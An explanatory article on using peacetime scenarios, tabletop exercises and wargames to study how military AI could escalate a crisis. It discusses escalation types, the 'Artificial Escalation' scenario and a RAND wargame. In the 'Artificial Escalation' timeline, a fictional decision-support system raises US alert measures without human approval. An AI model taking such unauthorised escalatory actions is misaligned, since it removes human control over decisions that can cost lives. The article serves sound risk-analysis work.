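# Peacetime scenarios as a method for studying how military AI could escalate a crisis

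## Peacetime scenarios and the kinds of escalation they study

A peacetime scenario is a hypothetical series of events that begins while the states involved are not fighting each other. Researchers use these scenarios to study how military artificial intelligence (AI) already in service, such as a program that sorts satellite images or a patrol boat that steers itself, could help cause a crisis and escalate it into war. Some researchers write the scenario as a story, while others assign roles to officers, officials or students and let them decide what happens next.

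Researchers use scenarios because they have no past cases to count. An insurer can price the risk of fire from a long record of fires, but nobody has yet documented a war that a military AI system started. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the same difficulty in the study of nuclear war, where strategists have long relied on games because there are no nuclear wars between states to observe.

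The absence of wars started by AI so far is no reason for reassurance. The US Defense Department launched Project Maven, a programme that has since produced its main AI command system, in 2017. If every year since then had carried the same chance *p* of a war started by AI, the probability of nine quiet years in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁹, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 28%. Nine quiet years are therefore compatible with a negligible risk and also with one that no government would knowingly accept. The chance has probably not been constant, since armed forces use far more AI now than they did in 2017.

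*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, reports a near miss in the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran. An analyst entered information about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the material as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The resulting false report set off plans for a US military operation. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report again and found the error. CNN's story relies on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not answer its request for comment. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells the story at more length. One source said that the report "almost started a war". That is a guess about what Beijing would have done after a boarding, and researchers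 can use scenarios to examine such guesses.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one party considers important. The threshold might be a border, the first death, or the first use of a certain weapon. Thresholds are subjective, so the two sides may put them in different places. In 1995, for example, NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence site in Bosnia because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in that conflict as a major escalation.

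Analysts usually classify escalation by what the party that crossed the threshold intended. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer apply this classification to military AI in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

*Deliberate escalation* occurs when a state means to escalate. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British war economy. It knew this was a drastic step, though it did not expect the United States to enter the war as soon as it did. A state might similarly decide to strike first because it fears a rival's autonomous weapons could soon find and destroy its nuclear forces.

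*Inadvertent escalation* occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the act to cross its rival's threshold. In late 1950, US-led United Nations forces drove north in Korea after officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to signal its intention, but too subtly, and it sent in its army. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite could also cause inadvertent escalation if the satellite served both conventional and nuclear forces, because the victim might conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. Specialists use the term *entanglement* for cases where conventional and nuclear forces share sensors, communications or delivery systems.

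*Accidental escalation* results from a mistake, an unauthorised act or a technical failure. At Lexington, Massachusetts, in April 1775, someone fired a shot that neither commander had ordered while British troops and colonial militia faced each other on the village green. The exchange of fire that followed started a war that lasted more than six years. A modern equivalent would be an early-warning system falsely reporting an attack.

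The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Threats may deter a state that is considering deliberate escalation. They do nothing about inadvertent escalation, because the state does not know that it is about to escalate. It needs information about where its rival's threshold lies. The remedy for accidents is better engineering and stricter procedures.

In all three historical cases, parties that had not been fighting each other ended up at war, and a peacetime scenario has to explain how that happens. The shot at Lexington started the fighting, but the war grew out of years of political conflict. Few wars have broken out without any policymaker authorising them. A scenario in which a drone malfunctions and war follows is therefore incomplete unless it explains why leaders chose to fight over the malfunction when they could have apologised for it.

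The Chinese ship fits none of the three definitions neatly. The chatbot's error was a technical failure, which points to accidental escalation. But commanders would have ordered a boarding on purpose, presumably knowing that China would object. Such mixed cases are likely wherever AI is used as a *decision-support system*, software that analyses information or recommends actions to a human who decides. The mistake arises in the software, but a person chooses to act on it, often because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

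### Where a scenario starts

Peacetime scenarios in exercises on military AI begin with states that are not fighting each other, but how close those states are to war varies. Some scenarios begin in *peace*, with routine patrols, ordinary diplomacy and no particular dispute that needs leaders' attention. Only these scenarios can show how the crisis arose. Some begin in *tension*, when a dispute is active and forces are on heightened watch, though nobody expects fighting within days. Many begin in *open crisis*, when leaders believe that fighting may start soon and have little time to decide.

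The yearly risk of war between two states is roughly the chance that a crisis arises multiplied by the chance that a crisis ends in war. If two states have one serious crisis every ten years, and one crisis in twenty leads to war, their yearly risk is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. Suppose both then adopt AI for intelligence work, and it makes them worse at handling a crisis, so that one in ten leads to war. If the AI also helps them read each other better in quiet times and halves the number of crises, the yearly risk is 5% × 10%, still 0.5%. If it instead doubles the number of crises through false alarms, the risk quadruples to 20% × 10%, or 2%. A game that started in the crisis would give the same result in both cases, because it measures only the chance that a crisis ends in war.

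Starting a scenario in the middle of a crisis also changes what the players want. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) observes that escalation tends to reinforce itself, because a crisis gives each side a new aim, to avoid losing. Players who start mid-crisis have that aim from the outset. They might never have acquired it if the scenario had begun six months earlier.

Organisers still have an understandable reason to skip the peacetime phase. They may have their players for only a day, and a game that starts in peace can end without any escalation.

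### Narratives, games and forecasts

The word "scenario" covers several kinds of work that answer different questions. One invented example helps distinguish them. Two states at peace share a disputed strait, which one of them patrols with uncrewed boats. The boats' software classifies the ships they meet, and one day it labels the other state's fishing vessel a minelayer.

In a *written narrative*, an author decides each step that follows, until the two navies are shooting or the dispute ends without a fight. A narrative can show whether a path to war exists and which steps it requires. A reader can then check each step, such as whether the patrol boat would have had permission to fire, or whether the fishing vessel's government would have heard about the incident before the press did. The narrative cannot show that real officers would behave as written, and it does not give a probability.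 Adding steps can make a story more convincing even though it makes the whole story less likely. If a story has eight steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of about 17%.

A *tabletop exercise* is a guided discussion in which participants in assigned roles say how they would respond to a scenario. The organisers present the mislabelled vessel, hear what the naval commander and the foreign minister would do, and then introduce an *inject*, a new piece of information or event, such as a video of the incident that may be fake. Tabletop exercises are good for learning who believes they have authority to act, what they would want to know first, and where their procedures have gaps. They are less useful for studying how opposing sides interact, because no opponent is trying to exploit the participants' answers.

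In a *wargame*, opposing players make decisions under rules, and those decisions change what happens next. Panda and Reddie separate games that teach from games that answer a question. They divide the second kind into games that examine a new problem and games designed for repeated play.

Researchers use an *exploratory game* to look for possibilities in a new problem. A team might run the strait incident once or twice and find that the players worry less about the fishing vessel than about whether the rival has hacked the boats, a possibility the organisers had overlooked. With so few runs, the outcome itself means little. Panda and Reddie stress that the value lies in how and why players reached their decisions, so they regard the discussion after the game as essential.

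In an *analytic game*, organisers test a hypothesis by repeating the game, varying one feature of the scenario, the *treatment*, and holding the rest constant. Half the groups might learn that software labelled the vessel a minelayer, and the other half that a sailor did. If the groups with the software retaliate less often, and there are enough groups to rule out chance, the organisers have evidence that the source of the error affects how such players respond, but not evidence of how often patrol boats mislabel ships.

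A *forecast* gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a set date, for example a 2% chance that the two navies exchange fire before the end of 2030. The forecaster need not explain how the event would come about. Comparing a forecaster's probabilities with what happens will eventually show how good they were, though for rare events this takes many forecasts or many years. Forecasts are easy to confuse with game results because both can be percentages. If 12 out of 20 groups end the strait game at war, the 60% describes only those groups, with that briefing and starting point, and is not an estimate of the chance of war in the strait.

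### What armed forces use AI for

A peacetime scenario needs an AI application that armed forces could plausibly use before fighting starts. For most of the past decade, diplomats concentrated on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. SIPRI's review of 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, notes that the discussion has widened since 2023 to targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, and that reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine drew policymakers' attention to decision-support systems. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) add logistics and training to the list and count miscalculation and unintended escalation among the security risks.

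*Intelligence analysis* is probably the most ordinary of these uses, and it goes on every day in peacetime. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, an article in the Russian newspaper AiF, summarises a review of ten AI projects by the US federal auditor, the Government Accountability Office, as showing that US intelligence bodies already use AI to search satellite images and video for military objects. General-purpose chatbots are also available. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a trade-press article about the Pentagon's AI chief, reports that the department's portal GenAI.mil now offers tools from OpenAI and xAI alongside Google's Gemini.

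The best-documented case of *decision support* is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and has the company Palantir as its main software integrator. It combines sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface, where users identify targets, compare possible responses and follow the results. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes Maven's part in the war and cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That count includes all strikes, whether or not Maven was involved. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths, while the White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one. Maven's use has since spread well beyond targeting. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six,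 eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, and ExecutiveGov lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among its newer uses.

Other countries are moving in the same direction, though there is less public evidence about them. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* says that Russia, China and Israel have adopted sophisticated decision-support systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

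Some *autonomous vehicles* are already at sea, while others are still in development. OECD's *AI-Enabled Drone Boat Rescues Downed US Pilots Near Oman* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that an uncrewed US Navy boat found and rescued two helicopter pilots near the Strait of Hormuz. An AI system wrote the summary, so the claim that the boat did this autonomously needs better support. AiF describes work on automatic target recognition for the Navy's uncrewed vessels and on CHAOS, a Special Operations Command project that would let air and sea drones from different manufacturers act together without step-by-step human control.

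In *cyber operations*, US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, to bring data from many sources into one interface. The interface is based on a language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text. This is a tool for people who conduct operations, which is quite different from software that attacks on its own.

Public evidence is scarcest for *early warning*, the detection of an attack before it lands. The US Space Force is introducing AI to watch objects in orbit and pick out possible threats, such as by telling a disguised weapon from ordinary debris. In their SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer list early threat detection among the functions AI could take on inside *nuclear command, control and communications*, or NC3, the systems states use to detect attack and to order nuclear use. Just over half of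 the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that AI outside the nuclear systems can still affect those decisions, for example by making leaders believe they have less time to decide.

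## How a peacetime scenario is built

The builder of a peacetime scenario usually starts with a research question, then chooses the states, the AI application and the triggering event. The builder then works out what each side sees and believes, where people have to make decisions, and which outcome to record. Finally, experts check whether the scenario is plausible. The disputed strait with its uncrewed patrol boats can illustrate most of these steps.

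### The question and the states

A scenario needs a question specific enough that its designers know what to vary and what to record. In the strait game, the question is whether players retaliate less often for a software error than for a sailor's error, so the designers vary the source of the error and record whether players retaliate. A question like "Is AI dangerous in a crisis?" is too vague to identify either.

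The question also determines how far the story has to run. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, separates the risk of miscalculation, where AI compromises a decision to use force or damages relations between states, from the risk of escalation. A scenario about miscalculation can stop once a minister acts on a false report, but one about escalation has to continue until somebody crosses a threshold or backs down.

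The choice of states can affect how a scenario ends as much as the choice of software. In their SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer list features that would make the same false alarm more or less dangerous. Russia and the United States keep nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes on warning of an attack, whereas China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. The French, Russian and US leaders can each order a nuclear strike alone, while China may require a collective decision. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so their missiles would arrive sooner and leave less time to check a warning. States with small arsenals also have more reason to fear that AI will help a rival find and destroy their nuclear forces.

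The builder also needs evidence about how the chosen states talk to each other. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, recalls that China cut military channels with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Chinese officials also left the US defence secretary's calls unanswered during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. The two armed forces reopened their channels late that year. An unanswered hotline is therefore realistic in a US–China scenario, but the builder should explain why nobody picks up.

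### The AI application and its errors

The builder of a scenario has to specify what the AI system does, how it goes wrong and who supervises it, not just that it malfunctions.

Chernavskikh and Palayer divide decision-support systems by function. Descriptive systems organise information, predictive systems anticipate events, and prescriptive systems recommend actions. In the strait, the software might plot every vessel on a map, predict which ones will enter the shipping lane, or recommend boarding one of them. Even a descriptive system can make an officer more likely to confront the fishing vessel, for example by showing it in red on the map.

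*AI Accidents*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts AI failures into three types. In a *robustness failure*, the system malfunctions in unusual conditions, such as when the boats' software first encounters a fishing vessel with a crane in heavy rain. In a *specification failure*, the system pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. If they penalised it only for missing minelayers, it may flag anything with a crane. In an *assurance failure*, people cannot properly monitor or control the system, perhaps because the screen ashore shows the label but not how uncertain the software is about it.

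How often the software errs also matters. Suppose the boats classify 2,000 harmless vessels a month and wrongly label one in a thousand a minelayer. That makes two false alarms a month, or 240 in ten years. If one real minelayer appears in that time and the software catches it, only one of the 241 alarms is real. Officers ashore would soon learn to discount the alarms, so the builder has to explain why the officer on duty believes this one. Perhaps the rival has just threatened to close the strait, or the navy installed the software only a week ago.

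Human supervision is easy to get wrong in a scenario because "a human approves the recommendation" sounds like a safeguard. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action, so a scenario builder cannot assume that its safeguards apply. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, adds that putting a human in front of a machine does not automatically reduce the risk. A scenario is more informative if it specifies how many alarms the officer handles in a shift, how long they have for each, and whether they can see the camera image as well as its label.

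### How AI could push a crisis towards war

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) adapts political scientist Barry Posen's 1991 model of how a conventional war could turn nuclear without either side intending it. Johnson argues that AI could aggravate each of the three causes Posen identified.

One is the *security dilemma*, in which what a state does to protect itself can make its rival less safe. A navy may want submarine-tracking AI purely for defence, but a rival that keeps nuclear missiles on its submarines will see it as a threat to its deterrent. The threat does not have to be real. Johnson finds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate US military AI, often citing outdated or inaccurate projections of budgets and deployments.

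Another cause is the *fog of war*, the confusion surrounding military operations, which AI-generated disinformation could make worse. After a 2019 terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, false and doctored images spread on social media during an election campaign and encouraged calls for retaliation against Pakistan. Posen also blamed *offensive doctrine*. If a state's war plans begin with strikes on command centres and air defences, its enemy may be unable to tell a conventional campaign from the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

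Johnson applies the model mainly to crises and conventional wars already under way, so it is more useful for the end of a peacetime scenario than for the beginning. The security dilemma is the exception because it also explains how mistrust grows between states that are not fighting.

In a 2023 policy brief for CSET, Hoffman and Kim start from technical failures and match them to the three kinds of escalation. An attack that uses AI, or that interferes with the enemy's AI, can set off unforeseen failures and cause accidental escalation. AI that is insecure, badly trained or unsuited to the problem can give leaders false information, and they may then escalate inadvertently. Deliberate escalation can follow when a state discovers that someone has compromised its AI. The state no longer knows which of its forces it can rely on, and if war looks imminent, it may act while it still can.

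Scenario builders turn these general accounts into more specific mechanisms. The most familiar is *shortened decision time*. If AI lets one side plan and strike faster, the other has less time to check a warning or contact its rival. But Johnson notes that AI could also make early warning more accurate and reduce false alarms, especially for countries that lack the advanced satellites and radars of the United States and Russia. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think, so a builder who assumes they will have less should explain what uses up the time saved.

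AI may also produce *wrong or opaque recommendations*. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish puzzles, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from mysteries, such as what a rival intends. Software can calculate the impact point because physical laws determine it, but it is much less reliable at inferring intentions from actions. If its reasoning is hidden, a leader may trust its guess about a rival's intentions as much as its calculation of where a missile will land.

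*Automation bias* can then lead an officer to turn a bad recommendation into an order. Even an operator who understands the system well may accept its output because the data are too complex to check in the time available. The usual counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 chose not to report what turned out to be a false nuclear alarm. If every officer in a scenario accepts the system's output, the scenario needs to explain why none of them doubts it as Petrov did.

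A rival can also cause errors by *tampering* with the AI. It might corrupt the system so that the AI misjudges threats, or disable it so that a response comes too late. The rival may want only a small advantage, but the victim has to consider whether the tampering is preparation for war.

Conventional uses of AI can affect nuclear forces through *entanglement*, the overlap between nuclear and conventional systems. US early-warning satellites look for both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander system fires missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. If AI makes a conventional attack on such systems seem more likely to succeed, the country that owns them has more reason to fear for its nuclear forces.

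Two automated forces can interact dangerously even if each works as its designers intended. Suppose each side's software responds to any rise in the other's alert level with a rise 80% as large. If one side goes up by 1 point, the other goes up by 0.8, the first then adds 0.64, and so on. The rises shrink toward zero and add up to 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 points. If each response is instead 110% of the rise before it, the rises keep growing and the total has no limit. Neither side can tell which will happen by testing only its own software, because the result also depends on the rival's.

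The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial Escalation* (2023), an opinion article that accompanied a film of the same name, compares such a spiral to the "flash crash" of 2010, when competing trading programs wiped trillions of dollars off US share prices in under an hour. Prices recovered most of the loss that day, but the deaths of a ship's crew could not be reversed.

Chinese military scholars share many of these concerns. Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, most of them by people with ties to the armed forces or the defence industry. The great majority fear that faster operations and delegating decisions to machines could let a conflict escalate out of control. They think complex systems that nobody can fully explain will make miscalculation more likely. They also describe autonomous weapons worsening a crisis and cyber operations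 spreading into wider conflict.

One of their pathways begins in peacetime, when states race to build military AI and deploy it before testing it properly. A malfunction then starts the escalation. Scholars at China's National University of Defense Technology likewise expect AI to make both the outbreak and the escalation of crises less predictable.

These fears conflict with established Chinese thinking, which holds that Beijing can control a military crisis and even profit from it. Bresnick cautions that the articles are not authoritative guidance, and he sees no sign that official policy will change soon. A builder could therefore plausibly write a Chinese commander as either confident or worried about escalation. The scenario should state which, because the choice will affect how readily the commander retaliates.

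### From the triggering event to the outcome

The triggering event should be something that could happen in peacetime, and the builder has to explain why the two governments do not settle it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) gives a short example, the "2030 Flash War". During a period of tension, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel on a routine navigation exercise in the Taiwan Strait. Chinese command software classifies the collision as deliberate and recommends sending drones and mobilising missile defences. Taiwan's systems treat this as aggression and automatically deploy coastal missile batteries. Within 48 hours the conflict becomes a limited nuclear exchange.

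The collision is believable, but Johnson skips the steps between the missile batteries and nuclear use. No named person or system gives an order to fire. A nuclear exchange also requires two nuclear-armed parties, but the story involves only China and Taiwan, and Taiwan has no nuclear weapons. Johnson's companion scenario, "Operation Island Freedom", opens with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, so it is not a peacetime scenario.

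After setting the trigger, the builder writes down what each side sees and believes, separately from what happened. In the strait, the navy that owns the boats knows that its software flagged a minelayer. The other government knows only that an armed drone blocked a fishing crew, and may assume that an admiral ordered it. Neither knows that heavy rain caused the software's error. In a game, organisers preserve these differences by briefing the teams separately.

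At each decision point, the builder specifies who decides, what they know, how long they have and what they are free to do. The options should include waiting, apologising and asking for an explanation. Organisers of a game also prepare injects, such as a video of the damaged fishing vessel, which can show how players respond to public anger. Announcing that the other navy has sunk a patrol ship is riskier, because the organisers have then escalated the crisis themselves and cannot count that step as a finding.

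The organisers also need to define the outcome in advance. "War" is too vague for the strait game, so they might record the first shot at a crewed vessel, the first death and the highest level of force each side used, along with the players' reasons. A peaceful ending has to be possible, because otherwise the exercise can show how a war might unfold but not whether one would start.

Finally, experts look for flaws in the story. An engineer can judge the software error, and a naval officer can judge the response to it. Reviewers should also ask what could have stopped each step. Chernavskikh and Palayer want scenarios to show where better training, independent checks on AI output or military hotlines would reduce the risk.

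For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022), staff at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, imagined worst cases between the United States and China and worked out which trends would have to combine to produce them. To check those trends, they turned them into questions for forecasters with strong records on the prediction platform Metaculus.

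### A published scenario: "Artificial Escalation"

The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Escalation* is a short fictional film from 2023 in which US, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders lose control of a crisis after AI has become part of nuclear command systems. The institute campaigns on the risks of AI, and it uses the film's web page to call for prohibitions on some uses of AI in NC3. It has also published a separate paper with policy recommendations on AI and nuclear weapons, and its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, discussed both the film and the need for AI regulation with TIME. The institute also funded the roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025). The institute's campaigning does not make the scenario wrong, but it does give the institute little reason to write a version in which a telephone call ends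 the crisis.

The Future of Life Institute also published the film's backstory as a timeline with sources beside the events, which makes the scenario unusually easy to check. The timeline begins in 2023, when the United States and China are at peace but are rivals over Taiwan and computer chips. The crisis starts on 26 October 2032, during a period of tension. By then the US joint command network includes TLDR, a fictional decision-support system that its makers trained on simulations until its advice closely matched that of human experts. China has a similar system called TLDR-China.

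The times below are US Mountain Time.

| When | What happens | What has a basis in cited facts or research | What the institute invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | The rivalry over Taiwan and chips continues, China enlarges its nuclear arsenal, and both countries add AI to military command | US chip restrictions, China's nuclear expansion and the US plan for a joint command network | TLDR, its manufacturer and TLDR-China |
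| 2031 | The US gives Taiwan cruise missiles that can carry nuclear warheads; China drops its no-first-use policy | China's existing policy and research on Chinese nuclear thinking | Both decisions |
| 2:18–2:26 | A Chinese drone strays into Taiwanese airspace and Taiwan shoots it down; China tests an AI cyberweapon in response, and it spreads into US nuclear command systems | Chinese interest in disrupting enemy command networks | The malfunction, the weapon and the secret link between networks |
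| 2:27–2:41 | Both sides' systems raise alert levels and launch cyberattacks; China sends underwater drones closer to US submarines; attempts to communicate fail | Research on escalation through cyberattacks; weak US–China crisis channels | The automated responses and the drones |
| 2:42–2:43 | The submarine USS Nebraska fires a decoy torpedo; a Chinese drone destroys itself nearby and sinks the submarine | The submarine class; Russian work on an autonomous nuclear torpedo | The encounter and the sinking |
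| 2:44–3:15 | The US president approves a cyberattack that disables missiles carrying 176 Chinese warheads | Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme | The attack and its success |
| 3:00–3:32 | Taiwan fires 34 conventional cruise missiles at the mainland; China concludes that a nuclear first strike has begun | Research on Taiwanese defence and Chinese war plans | The strike and the misreading |
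| 3:51–3:55 | China launches 376 nuclear warheads and the US launches 699 | Estimates of nuclear arsenals | China's switch to launching on warning, and the exchange |

The citations mostly support the setting, by showing that a programme or doctrine exists or that specialists have considered a danger. They do not show that one event would lead to the next. The figures for the aftermath also need care, because nearly 8 billion people starve in the backstory, almost everyone on Earth, while the institute's page for the film puts the possible toll of a nuclear winter at two in three people.

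In the scenario, China launches its missiles 93 minutes after its drone goes astray. A reader can find which steps the nuclear exchange depends on by removing each in turn and asking whether the exchange would still follow.

Without the cyberweapon, the incident might well end with a lost drone. Taiwan's decision to shoot is plausible enough, and the institute cites a 2022 study suggesting that strategists forgive an opponent's AI errors less readily than human ones. China's response is harder to believe. Its commanders have been looking for an excuse to try the weapon, and they have made the test a priority in TLDR-China, so the software proposes it even when another option would otherwise rank higher. They expect to learn about Taiwanese and US network defences, but that motive fits quiet espionage better than an attack minutes after a shoot-down, when the other side expects retaliation.

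The weapon must then reach the US nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3). The Taiwanese network is heavily connected to the US joint command network, which has links to NC3 that the United States has publicly denied having. Without these links, the attack would be a serious intrusion into Taiwanese and US conventional networks but would not threaten the US nuclear deterrent.

The automated systems do the most damage in the next few minutes. In one stretch of less than half a minute, each side's software reacts to the other's preparations. TLDR readies US missile defences without human approval, although US plans in the story leave that step until late to avoid alarming China. The Chinese system has a rule that treats the step as an early sign of a US first strike. Requiring human approval would slow the escalation but might not stop it, because the operators in the story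 accept what the software recommends. One treats a recommendation to move to DEFCON 2, the second-highest US alert level, almost as an order.

The loss of the US submarine Nebraska is an accident. The Chinese drone is programmed not to attack without a special code, but it is also programmed to destroy itself to avoid capture, and it does so too close to the submarine.

The president and senior advisers make the most consequential US decision themselves, with time for a furious debate. They choose to sabotage Chinese nuclear missiles, using tools supplied by AI, because they consider this a proportionate reply. Beijing later counts the sabotage as evidence of a first strike, which is the kind of inadvertent escalation that Johnson's model predicts. The US decision does not depend on a software error, and one adviser who saw the danger could have changed the outcome.

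The final steps depend on policies adopted before the crisis. Taiwan's cruise missiles take at least 30 minutes to reach their targets. That is long enough for someone to tell China that they carry conventional warheads, but there is no trusted channel for doing so, and the United States has refused inspections. China has also adopted a launch-on-warning posture. If it still kept its warheads apart from its launchers, it could hardly fire 376 of them within 19 minutes of concluding that an attack had begun. A working hotline, an inspection agreement or a slower launch procedure might have prevented the nuclear exchange even with all the AI in place.

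The backstory cites Wehsener and colleagues for the odds of some of the scenario's ingredients. Their forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would integrate a neural network, a common type of AI, into NC3 by 2028 and that this would be public knowledge by 2038. For China the figure was 15%. Requiring the integration to become public lowers both numbers considerably. One forecaster, for example, put Chinese integration at 70% but the chance of its becoming public at only 15%, which gives just over 10% for both. The forecasters also gave a 19% chance of a US–China air or naval incident with military casualties before 2028, and a 5% chance that China would abandon no-first-use by then. The deadlines for the events themselves all fall years before the fictional crisis. None of the questions covers the secret network link, the sinking of the submarine or the president's decision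 to sabotage the missiles.

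## RAND's game of an Asian crisis between automated forces

The players of a wargame can take a crisis somewhere its organisers did not expect, unlike the fully scripted crisis in *Artificial Escalation*. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight co-authors for the US research organisation RAND, presents an early wargame on military AI. The researchers wanted to know how AI and autonomous forces might change *deterrence*, persuading a rival not to act by making action look too harmful or risky. In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the question behind the game was whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if states make decisions at machine speed.

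The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. RAND's summary is based on a single wargame and does not give the number of players.

The game's setting put the four states in open rivalry, though they were not fighting when play began. China's first move was to declare that it would impose its will on the region.

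China left many battlefield decisions to AI and had a central decision-support system called Laoshi, but its forces were less modern and relied more on crewed vessels. The United States and Japan left most decisions to people, though machines made up more of their force. They also had crewed warships, and at one point they let the missile defences on those ships operate fully autonomously.

### From a cyberattack to a missile strike

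The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, published an account of the moves in December 2020. After China's declaration, the United States launched a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier to cut it off from Laoshi. The attack had little effect because China had not modernised its carriers enough to depend much on that connection. Japan and the United States then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, during which they set their missile defences to full autonomy. China watched the exercises but took no other action.

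China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The US side could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China then escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-based drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. The first ship sunk was an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces against the new blockade, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets around the Senkakus. Some missiles got through the defences, and the fleets withdrew out of range with damage and casualties. China declared victory. The game ended there, but the US side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

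Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring much. In the RAND interview, she says the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and that it was a different game afterwards. But the players had already crossed several thresholds by then. The United States had attacked a warship's network before anyone fired a shot, and China had sunk a merchant vessel.

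### What a lost drone signals

RAND distinguishes between who makes the decisions and who is physically present on the battlefield. When an officer ashore orders a drone to fire, a human makes the decision and a machine is present. The reverse is true when software selects which port a crewed destroyer should blockade.

According to the Sasakawa account, RAND considers escalation less likely, and mistakes less serious, when people make the decisions and machines are in the field. People can stop a bad action, and losing a machine creates less pressure for revenge than losing a crew. RAND considers it most dangerous when machines make the decisions and people are in the field, because the machines may do something unforeseen and the other side's response will kill people.

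A warship's crew also helps it deter attack. A rival knows that sinking a crewed ship will kill sailors and make it hard for their government to do nothing. If the ship is uncrewed, the rival may expect only a protest and a demand for compensation. RAND therefore suggests that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. It also suggests that allies may not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment to defend them. The two findings are compatible if allies care mostly about whether the United States has sent useful forces, while rivals care about what would happen if they attacked those forces.

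Uncrewed forces can therefore make each incident less dangerous and still increase the total risk. Suppose a rival would sink one crewed ship in ten years, with an 80% chance of armed retaliation. If the patrols were uncrewed, it might sink five vessels in the same period, each with a 20% chance of retaliation. The expected number of retaliations would rise from 0.8 to 1.

The Sasakawa account of the game suggests that China may have thought its attacks on the cargo ship and the aircraft carried little risk because nobody was aboard. The allies took the attacks more seriously and responded by sinking a crewed submarine. If China's commanders intended those attacks, this was inadvertent escalation.

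The loss of an uncrewed vessel can also be ambiguous when nobody is sure whose it was. In a 2026 report on a different wargame, the Atlantic Council describes long-range uncrewed submarines as expendable and harder to attribute than crewed ones. Being hard to attribute is useful for spying but less so for deterrence, since a rival that doesn't know Washington sent a vessel cannot take it as a warning from Washington.

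RAND's players also changed the autonomy settings on their systems to show resolve, as the allies did with their missile defences. This can signal resolve because a commander who has handed the decision to a machine cannot easily back down at the last moment. But a ship looks much the same from outside whichever setting it uses, so the signal works only if the rival learns about the change, believes it, and understands it as a warning rather than as preparation for an attack.

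### What the players did and what RAND inferred

The sequence of moves, the Americans' confusion over the blockade and the use of autonomy settings as signals all occurred during the game. RAND inferred its ranking of human and machine combinations, which the game supports only weakly.

China used crewed forces and let machines make the decisions, while the allies used uncrewed forces and had humans make the decisions. Because both features differed between the sides, the game can't show whether machine decisions or human presence made China's conduct more escalatory. China was also the side trying to change the existing order, and it might have behaved aggressively without any AI. Separating these explanations would require at least two other games, one in which China's commanders made the decisions themselves and one in which its submarines had no crews.

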